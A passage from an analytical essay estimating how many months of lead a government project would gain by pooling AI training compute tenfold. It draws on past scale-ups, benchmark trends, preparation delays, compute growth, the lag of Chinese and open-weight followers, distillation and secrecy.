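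*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The conversion to months is therefore more reliable than any prediction in hours, at least for models within range of METR's tasks.

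The best models are now beyond that range. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Past scale-ups as a test

Several developers have made large jumps in training compute since GPT-4, which gives a rough test of the predictions, although they all changed other things too. The table compares each change in index score with the gain expected from compute alone, at about nine points for a tenfold step (own arithmetic). It uses release dates from Epoch AI's data and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

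| Comparison | Time between releases | Change in compute | Predicted from compute | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 months | Little or none | About 0 | +8.1 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 23 months | 5x to 20x | +6 to +12 | +11.4 |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 4 months | 4x or more, perhaps 10x | +6 to +9 | +8.3 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 3 months | 1.25x | +1 | +7.8 |
| Grok 4 to GPT-5 | 1 month | 0.2x | −6 | +3.1 |

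#### GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI groups the model with Grok 3, which would mean it used about 20 times as much training compute as GPT-4. A run of 1e26 FLOP would be five times the size of GPT-4's.

GPT-4.5's gain of 11.4 points, or 0.49 on the original scale, falls within the range expected from compute alone. But the two models are almost two years apart, and at the average rate of 0.30 units a year, software should have added about 14 points in that time, for a total of 20 to 26 (own arithmetic). The actual gain was about half of that total.

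Part of the shortfall is because the average rate of software progress includes the arrival of reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 was not one. Its small lead over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Sonnet was trained with about as much compute as GPT-4, yet by October 2024 it scored 8 points higher. GPT-4.5 came out four months later with several times the compute and scored only 3 points higher than Sonnet. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Sonnet.

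Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason step by step, three days before GPT-4.5 came out. Epoch AI estimates that its training used around 3.4e25 FLOP, with wide uncertainty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4 points higher than GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 compares better with OpenAI's own earlier work, scoring 8 points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the company's previous main model without step-by-step reasoning. If GPT-4o used around a tenth of the compute, the gain is close to the prediction, but OpenAI has not published a figure for that model either. Comparing models from one developer is a fairer test of the effect of compute because it holds more of the software fixed. The Anthropic comparison shows how easily another developer's better methods can cancel the gain from compute.

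#### Grok 2 to Grok 3

xAI's step from Grok 2 to Grok 3 is the closest historical parallel to a sudden jump in compute. Grok 3 used about 4e26 FLOP and was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 1e26. Grok 2 must therefore have used less than 1e26, which makes the step at least fourfold, and it was probably around tenfold.

The score rose by 8.3 points between the two versions in the index, compared with the 9 predicted for a tenfold step. They were released only a few months apart, so general software progress may have added about 2 points at the average rate (own arithmetic). xAI was a young company catching up with older rivals, so it presumably also improved its data and methods. Compute itself may therefore have contributed somewhat less than 9 points. This case still supports the prediction better than any other.

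Grok 3 did not put xAI far ahead. It scored 139.1 on the index, 8 points below OpenAI's o3, which came out a week after the version of Grok 3 in Epoch AI's data. Grok-3 mini, a smaller reasoning model that xAI released that June, scored 2 points higher than Grok 3.

#### Grok 3 to Grok 4

The next step raised total training compute by only a quarter. At the average slope, that would have added one point, but the score rose by almost eight. xAI had kept pretraining at a similar size and increased reinforcement learning about tenfold.

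Total compute was therefore a poor guide to the gain, which weakens any forecast based only on the size of a run. It also suggests that a tenfold step could bring more than nine points if the extra compute goes into a stage of training that developers have neglected. By late 2026, reinforcement learning is less likely to be such a stage, because it already takes a large share of the compute in frontier runs.

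METR's measurements cover a longer span. On its original tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 109 minutes for Grok 4, a factor of 20, while training compute grew 25-fold. At an elasticity of 0.454, compute accounts for a factor of 4.3, about half of the total on a logarithmic scale (own arithmetic). The other half came from 28 months of software improvements, which a project that increased its compute 25-fold overnight would not get.

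#### Grok 4 and GPT-5

GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. Based on compute alone, it would be expected to score 6 points lower than Grok 4, but it scored 3 points higher.

At the average slope, the difference in methods between the two companies was worth about an elevenfold increase in compute (own arithmetic). METR's horizons show the same pattern. With a fifth of the compute, GPT-5 should have had a horizon of about 50 minutes on the original tasks, but METR measured 138 minutes. Transformer reported that some observers suspected xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

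This does not contradict the estimate of what compute adds when software stays fixed, since the software clearly differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fits the prediction. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it was trained with 1.5e26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's compute. That implies a gap of about 5 points, and Grok 4 was 4 points ahead. The GPT-5 comparison does show that a tenfold lead in compute is worth no more than the existing differences in method between leading companies. A project that took over a lab with weaker methods and scaled them up tenfold might only match the leader.

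Training compute also excludes the experiments used to develop GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Some of the progress that looks like better software therefore came from the compute OpenAI used to find better methods.

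Over a longer interval, the model in *A Rosetta Stone* comes close to the actual gain. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, it predicts a gain of 0.98 units, with 0.27 from a fivefold increase in compute and 0.71 from 29 months of software progress. The actual gain was 1.05 (own arithmetic). This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-5 was among the models used to set the rate of software progress. By this calculation, the larger run accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement.

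### The models of 2026

No developer has published a compute figure for a leading model of 2026, so the same test cannot be run on them, but the index scores still limit how much larger runs can have contributed. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174, or 27 points more than Grok 4 had scored 16 months earlier. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, Fable 5.2 would have used 8.6 times as much compute as Grok 4, which would account for about 9 of the 27 points. To explain the whole gain, compute would have had to grow almost 900-fold, to more than 4e29 FLOP (own arithmetic). OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 would have needed about ten years for such a run.

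Some of the recent gains come from using more computing power on each answer, not from training. OpenAI's "Pro" models do this and score 2 to 3 points more than the ordinary versions. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 161.7, against 158.7 for GPT-5.5. A gain of 2 to 3 points is a quarter to a third of what a tenfold increase in training compute should add. Several of the models that set records on the index were Pro versions, so the trend partly reflects the use of more computing power per answer.

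According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Among models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it rose by 6 points a year. A nine-point step therefore equals 18 months of progress at the older pace and about 8 months at the newer one (own arithmetic).

The 14-point rate describes record-setting models up to June 2026, and progress may have sped up since. The trend predicted a score of about 168 when Fable 5.2 appeared. Fable scored 174, at the very top of the 90 percent prediction interval. The previous record, 169 for GPT-6 Astra, was also above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that Fable's score is a single data point.

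Caution about apparent accelerations is reasonable. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with perfectly steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

METR, which had better access, examined in October 2026 how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Cotra's summary of the result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, measured on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration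 at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The public scores are consistent with the finding. Anthropic's best score rose 12.6 points between October 2024 and September 2025, or 13.5 points a year. It rose another 27 points from then until Fable 5.2, or 24 points a year (own arithmetic). The second rate would be lower without Fable 5.2, so this check depends heavily on one model.

At 24 points a year, a tenfold step would be worth four and a half months of progress if it adds nine points, and two to two and a half months if the gain has shrunk to the 4 or 5 points that the upper end of Llama 3.1 suggests (own arithmetic). These figures apply only if the leading firm keeps up the faster pace after the step. If it falls back to 14 points a year, the nine-point step is again worth about eight months.

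## How long it takes to put the extra compute to use

The conversions so far assume the project could begin its large run immediately. In practice it would need time to gather chips and staff and to prepare a run of unusual size, and the baseline would keep rising during that time.

### What each month of delay costs

Suppose the project's capacity stays fixed during a delay of d months. The step that remains is:

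remaining step = S / g^(d/12)

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the leading firm's compute grows 2.1-fold in six months, so a tenfold advantage falls to 4.7-fold. The advantage falls to 2.2-fold after twelve months and disappears after a little over 18. Each month of delay takes one month off the 18.4 months of compute growth that the tenfold jump was worth at the start.

A shorter delay cancels the gain from a smaller increase in compute. Pooling five developers' chips gives a 3.5-fold increase, which equals ten months of growth at this rate, so a ten-month delay in using the extra compute would cancel the whole gain (own arithmetic).

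Fixed capacity is a pessimistic assumption, because the merging firms have chips on order and the project could take over those contracts. If its capacity grows h-fold a year, the formula becomes:

remaining step = S × (h / g)^(d/12)

The table applies both formulas to a tenfold increase in compute. The figures in brackets show how many months of compute growth the increase is still worth (own calculations). The middle case uses 3.3-fold growth, the recent rate for the world's stock of AI chips.

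| Delay | Capacity fixed | Capacity grows 3.3x a year | Capacity grows 4.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10x (18.4) | 10x (18.4) | 10x (18.4) |
| 3 months | 6.9x (15.4) | 9.3x (17.8) | 10x (18.4) |
| 6 months | 4.7x (12.4) | 8.6x (17.1) | 10x (18.4) |
| 12 months | 2.2x (6.4) | 7.3x (15.9) | 10x (18.4) |
| 18 months | 1.0x (0.4) | 6.3x (14.7) | 10x (18.4) |

Whether deliveries continue therefore matters more than the length of the delay. In the last column, the project's model still arrives later than it would have without the delay, but its advantage over the firm's model of the same date is unchanged.

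How many months of total progress a delay loses also depends on the project's methods. If software becomes three times as efficient every year, the tenfold step is worth 10.6 months without a delay. After a six-month delay with fixed capacity, it is still worth 7.1 months if the project's researchers keep up with the frontier and use the newest methods when the run starts. It is worth 4.6 months if the merger halts their research and the run uses six-month-old methods (own arithmetic).

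An analyst should subtract only the extra preparation time that the merger and the size of the run add. The leading firm also needs trial runs and post-training, and the trend in training compute already includes this usual preparation because it is based on models' release dates.

### Trial runs and faults at scale

Much of the work on a very large run has to happen in sequence. Developers first make trial runs at intermediate scale, often called derisking runs, to check whether methods that help small models still help bigger ones. During the main run, engineers deal with faults that smaller runs did not reveal. Most post-training and safety testing has to wait for the pretrained model.

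The best-documented example is GPT-4.5. OpenAI began its derisking runs a year before the main run, according to an account by Timewell. Engineers started from GPT-4's design, which they knew to be stable, then added new elements one at a time and checked that each still worked as the scale grew. Some changes that look promising in small experiments stop helping or do harm in large ones. Extra chips let a developer test more changes at once, but a trial that builds on an earlier one still has to wait for it to finish.

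The training software had to change as well. *GPT-4.5*, an online note about the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software stack as GPT-4. A merged project would face a harder software problem if it used several companies' chips and data centres in one run.

Some faults are so rare that engineers are unlikely to notice them until a run uses very many chips. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes one in torch.sum, a basic routine for adding numbers, that produced wrong results without stopping the run. Engineers needed a lot of time to trace it. Faults like this are slow to diagnose because nobody knows at first whether the cause is the hardware, the software or the training method.

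By late 2024, OpenAI had been working on GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, for more than 18 months and still meant to call it GPT-5. OODA Loop's *The next great leap in AI is behind schedule and crazy expensive* carries a news report describing at least two large training runs, each lasting months. New problems arose each time, and the results fell short of what researchers had hoped for. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024, but OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025, two years after GPT-4, according to *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025).

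That is about eight months later than Microsoft expected. If capacity stayed fixed, an overrun of that length would cut a tenfold step to 3.7-fold. Compared with the industry trend, however, GPT-4.5 was somewhere between on time and ten months late. A 5- to 20-fold increase over GPT-4 takes 13 to 24 months at 4.5-fold yearly growth, and GPT-4.5 came out after 23 months (own arithmetic). Its disappointing capability gain is a separate problem that faster preparation might not have solved.

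xAI's experience was much quicker. It built the first phase of its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, and made its roughly tenfold step from Grok 2 to Grok 3 within months. xAI was catching up with its rivals, though, so other companies had already shown that runs close to that size could work. A project ten times above the trend would have no such example to follow.

The number of trial runs the project needed would depend on what the leading firm had already done in private. The project's run would use ten times the trend value of 5e27 FLOP and a hundred times the compute of Grok 4's run. If no firm has yet trained at the trend value, the project would probably want to do so first. Berg and Ho's warning about sequential steps concerned a thousandfold increase, so it applies less strongly to a tenfold or hundredfold one.

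After pretraining, the developer has to turn the model into a usable system. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) combined new supervision techniques with training on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to train the model. It also tested the model's safety extensively before release. A government project might skip some tests meant for a public product, but it would have its own reasons to test a model much more capable than any before it.

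### Why a longer run does not make up for lost time

A project short of chips could extend its main training run. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first with a better model.

The argument is easiest to follow for a developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An early start gives the run more time but commits it to older technology. Epoch AI assumes that software efficiency improves threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, which together make 4.05-fold. A run of L years that ends on the chosen date then produces effective compute in proportion to:

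L / 4.05^L

Lengthening a run increases this quantity at first, because the extra time outweighs the disadvantage of older technology. It peaks at L = 1 / ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months (own arithmetic), and then falls. The peak matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The best length for a training run is shorter when technology improves faster. With tenfold yearly software progress, the same formula gives 4.6 months (own arithmetic). Developers can, with engineering effort, add new chips during a run, but Epoch AI still counts hardware progress as a reason to wait, because a developer that buys chips today gives up the chance to buy better ones.

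The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend it would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

A project with a fixed pool of chips would have even less reason to run for nine months, because it cares about its lead over a growing competitor. Extending a 100-day run to 8.6 months would give it 2.6 times the operations but delay the model by more than five months. If the leading firm's effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year, it would more than triple during that delay, leaving the project's advantage about a sixth smaller than after the 100-day run (own arithmetic).

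### Lead times for new hardware

The time between planning a model and deploying it also tends to grow with the amount of compute. In an essay on this lead time, Epoch AI gives a best guess of about one extra year for every tenfold increase. The same essay later works with eight months and considers four plausible, so the figure is a rough one. It comes from the obstacles a developer meets as its investment grows:

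| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory from scratch | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

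The rows below the first cover buying or building new hardware. A project that pools existing chips uses sites that companies have already built and connected to power, so this estimate is not a reason to subtract a year from its gain. The lead times do apply if the project also expands, as in Berg and Ho's larger estimate. Epoch AI says a government might shorten these lead times by spending heavily in advance, and some builds, such as Colossus, can take far less than the usual one to two years.

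Construction could delay even a pure merger if the project could not spread a training run over several sites. Its largest run would then have to fit in one data centre. The largest known data centre, which Anthropic already uses, has only about a ninth of the computing power that the five leading developers had between them at the end of 2025, so pooling would add almost nothing to the largest run until the project built a bigger site. Google and OpenAI have both trained models across sites, so this limit is probably not absolute, but nobody has publicly shown a run spread over most of the industry's chips.

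Longer lead times also slow the leading firm, so a given increase in compute is worth more months of progress. Epoch AI's essay predicted that they would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It assumed OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, based on spending up to mid-2025. The slowdown had not appeared by 2026, when OpenAI planned to triple its spending. The essay allows for a lag, since a firm can keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

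### Anthropic's six-week delay

The calculations so far measure progress by the dates of large training runs, but the two can diverge, as a decision by Anthropic shows. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

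Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress and got a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

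The main reason is that Anthropic's research and development continue. A companion piece, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), explains why holding back pretraining alone has limited effect. It discusses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree not to push pretraining past a common limit for a time. During such a pause, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and the first run afterwards could use all of them at once. That run would be better than the postponed one, and capabilities might return to somewhere near their original path.

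Developers could also keep improving the models they already have. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. Grok 4 showed a smaller gain that came mostly from post-training.

In the same model, delays to research slow progress far more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran waits of 14 and 60 days through the AI Futures Project's model and found that they postponed superintelligence by 37 and 126 days respectively. Researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, which limits each delay, but the delays accumulate because the wait applies to every new model.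 Lifland himself estimates that the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

All of these numbers come from one model, which has wide forecast ranges and assumes that AI does a growing share of the research. The difference between the two kinds of delay is probably more reliable than the exact number of days. For a merged project, this difference means that six months spent preparing a run while research continues would do much less damage than six months in which researchers change employers, wait for security clearance and lose access to their experiments. The formula at the start of the section gives the same remaining step in both cases.

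If postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays progress by only a few days, bringing one forward may gain much less time than the difference in dates suggests. But applying the same 5 to 7 percent to the tenfold step, which would reduce its 18 months to about one, would be a mistake. Anthropic postponed a run without making it smaller, and it could use the waiting time to improve the methods. A run with ten times the compute also produces a better model than the firm could otherwise have trained at that date. How many months of progress that is worth depends on the gain from compute at fixed software, and on how much of the capability the firm could have reached through post-training alone.

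## Whether the lead lasts after the step

A tenfold step puts the project ahead of where the leading firm would have been at the same date. But the firm would have kept adding chips, so the project keeps its full lead only if its compute grows at least as fast as the firm's would have. A foreign rival can also catch up with fewer chips by learning from the project's models and methods.

### A higher level and a faster growth rate

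A chart of the largest training run's compute by year can use a logarithmic scale, where each gridline stands for ten times the compute of the one below it. Steady growth then appears as a straight line, and faster growth as a steeper one. A one-off tenfold step lifts the project's line by one gridline but leaves its slope unchanged.

The vertical distance between the project's line and the baseline shows the ratio of their compute. The horizontal distance shows the project's lead, which is how long the baseline takes to reach the project's present level. If both grow at the same rate, the lines are parallel and neither distance changes. At 4.5-fold yearly growth, the project is 18 months ahead in both the first year and the tenth. It reaches every later level of compute 18 months early, but takes as long as before to get from one level to the next.

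If the firm's compute would have grown g-fold a year and the project's grows only h-fold, the lines converge. They meet after:

years = log(size of step) / log(g / h)

If the project's compute grows threefold a year and the firm's grows fourfold, a tenfold gap closes in about eight years. If the project's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the gap closes in about five. The table shows the project's compute advantage over that firm, with the lead in months of compute growth in brackets (own arithmetic).

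| Project's growth per year | At the step | After 2 years | After 4 years | Lines meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 10x (20) | 16x (24) | 24x (28) | Never |
| 4x | 10x (20) | 10x (20) | 10x (20) | Never |
| 3x | 10x (20) | 5.6x (15) | 3.2x (10) | After 8.0 years |
| 2.5x | 10x (20) | 3.9x (12) | 1.5x (4) | After 4.9 years |

The lines diverge only in the first row, which would require a government to keep increasing the project's compute faster than the firm would have. The lead in capability could also grow if the project's better models sped up its research.

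### Why a pooled project may grow more slowly

A firm's compute grows when the world's supply of chips grows or when the firm takes a larger share of it. OpenAI has benefited from both. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's share rose by about a third in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year.

Epoch AI then makes a deliberately simple projection in which the two firms start with 20 percent of the world's compute between them and keep growing fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If compute were spread more evenly among the top four or five developers, they could not keep outgrowing the world total for as long.

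After that, the leading firms could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. To keep up fourfold growth, companies would have to more than double their spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI still does not expect progress to stop abruptly, because even constant spending would keep adding to the stock of chips for years.

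A merged project would be close to this limit from the start. It could not gain share from the firms it had already absorbed, so its compute would grow roughly with world supply, at around threefold a year, whereas an independent leading firm could have kept growing fourfold a year for a while. A project that pooled only the five leading developers could still gain some share, since they held under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it would have less room to grow this way than any one of them had alone.

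The project could also run short of money. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and according to Epoch AI, such revenue and the investment it attracts are how the two firms win a larger share of the world's chips. If the project stopped serving customers to make a larger run, it would lose that income, and the government would have to pay for threefold growth itself.

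### The share the leading firm would have gained anyway

If the project controls a whole pool of chips, its advantage over the leading firm is one divided by the share of the pool the firm would otherwise have had. The advantage is tenfold if that share is 10 percent and 2.5-fold if it is 40 percent. The firm's share would take 4.8 years to rise from 10 to 40 percent if its compute grew fourfold a year and the pool grew threefold (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's projection gives a similar result, with two equal firms each going from 10 percent of the world's compute to about 40 percent in five years.

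The converging lines in the chart would therefore probably never meet, because the firm would have to gain every chip in the pool. More plausibly, its share would level off and the lines would then run parallel. If its share levelled off at 40 percent and both the firm's and the project's compute then grew threefold a year, the project would keep a lead of ten months of compute growth, half its initial lead (own arithmetic).

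Pooling immediately captures a share of compute that the leading firm might have gained over several years. A government can do this only once, because no large rivals remain to absorb afterwards. Waiting also makes the step smaller. If the leading firm already had 40 percent of the pool when the government merged the industry, the step would be at most 2.5-fold.

Companies have begun to do some of this pooling themselves. Anthropic now rents chips from SpaceXAI, including the whole Colossus 1 data centre. That data centre has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic).

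But the leading firms' share may not keep rising. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue growth. Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models can cost as little as a fiftieth as much as the leading ones for routine work, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). If many customers switch, the leading firms will have less money for chips, and the project's advantage over them will shrink more slowly or not at all.

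### How far behind followers are

Compute ratios are a poor guide to how long a foreign rival would take to match the project, because followers can reach a given capability with less compute than the leader used. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Yet Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

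Several groups measured the lag in 2026, some for Chinese models and some for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These categories overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested two such models, GLM-5.2 (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026) and DeepSeek V4 (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The British government's AI Security Institute tested only hacking ability (UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The bloggers scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used public indexes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results.

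| Follower | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | CAISI's overall score | 8 | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's overall score | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking tests | 4–7 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
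| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 91 percent. On a private test, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the longer lags measured on private tests are probably more accurate.

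Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, caused the sharpest disagreement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, and that its release upset the usual estimate of a 6-to-12-month lag. Government testers found a much wider gap in hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It fully took over the target in none of 41 tasks based on flaws in browser software, while the best American models did so in 20.

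It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In hacking it has narrowed, given that UK AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and American action against copying.

### Looking back and looking forward

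Most published lags are the number of months since the leader was at the follower's present level, but the time gained from a tenfold step is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 calculated both and found that Kimi K3 matched American models from about five months earlier. But on current trends, Moonshot and Z.ai would need almost nine months from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, to match that model. On the trend for all Chinese models, matching it would take 11 months.

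The two measures differ even more after a sudden step. Suppose two developers are level and one multiplies its compute by ten. A month later, the other developer has only just passed the level both had just before the step, so the backward-looking lag in compute is one month. The forward-looking lag is 18 months from the start, and the backward-looking lag takes 18 months to reach that figure (own arithmetic, assuming 4.5-fold annual growth for both). Newspaper reports that a rival was only a few months behind would therefore be a poor guide to the size of the project's lead in its first year.

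Measuring the gap in scores avoids some of this problem. According to Epoch AI, the four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 points a year, so 8 points represent seven months of progress (own arithmetic). A tenfold increase in training compute should add a similar amount, 9 points.

### How followers save compute

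Aaron Scher's estimate that software efficiency improves 20-fold a year describes followers better than leaders. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher looked at the least compute that any developer had used to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell 60-fold a year in a weighted average across levels, and 16-fold at the median.

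This rate measures how fast others can repeat something a developer has already done. They know it is possible, they have some idea of the method, and they can often use the first model to train their own.

If training efficiency improves 20-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the project's compute would match the project's model in about nine months without adding chips. If the follower's compute also tripled every year, it would need less than seven months. Across Scher's range of 2-fold to 200-fold a year, the nine-month estimate could be anything from 5 to 40 months (own arithmetic).

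A tenfold step would add to the lead American firms already have. If the follower started with a hundredth of the project's compute instead of a tenth, its wait would double by the same calculation, from just under 7 months to 13 or 14. It might wait longer still, because copying probably gets harder as the gap widens. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same broad range of abilities.

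### Distillation and the two kinds of lead

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is probably the follower's biggest advantage. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models.

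Suppose distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by five. A project with ten times the follower's compute then has only twice as much effective compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13.5-fold a year, the lead in capability falls from 10.6 months to about three (own arithmetic).

The project still has ten times the follower's compute, so it can run about ten times as many copies of a model of the same size, carry out more experiments and train a larger successor. The follower has matched one model and has to start copying again when the project releases the next. The three months matter most to someone worried about what a rival could do with a particular model, while the tenfold ratio matters more to someone interested in who will have the best model five years later.

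Followers can also copy methods without using the leader's models. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Still, even a follower that learned every detail on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because leaders copy from followers too.

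### Whether secrecy would lengthen the lead

A government project would not have to sell access to its models, and without access rivals could not distil them. The project could also keep its own methods secret while copying those its rivals published. In the example above, blocking distillation would restore the lead in capability from three months to 10.6 months.

Companies already hold some models back. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 argues that such delays make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are.

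How much secrecy would add depends on how much followers now rely on distillation, which observers disagree about. The newsletter Interconnects attributes Kimi K3's strength to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training tools, with distillation from American models contributing relatively little at most. If so, a closed project would deny its rivals much less than the example suggests, because they would still have their own researchers, published work and each other's open models.

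Secrecy also fails if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The thief would gain the project's capability at once, but not its chips. In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson expect one project to be harder to steal from than several. Better security would effectively lengthen the American lead, because planners could discount it less for the risk of theft. But a single project would be a more tempting target. China might attack harder and earlier, before the defences were ready, and a very large project would have more people and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation is more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from China.

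### If the rival consolidates too

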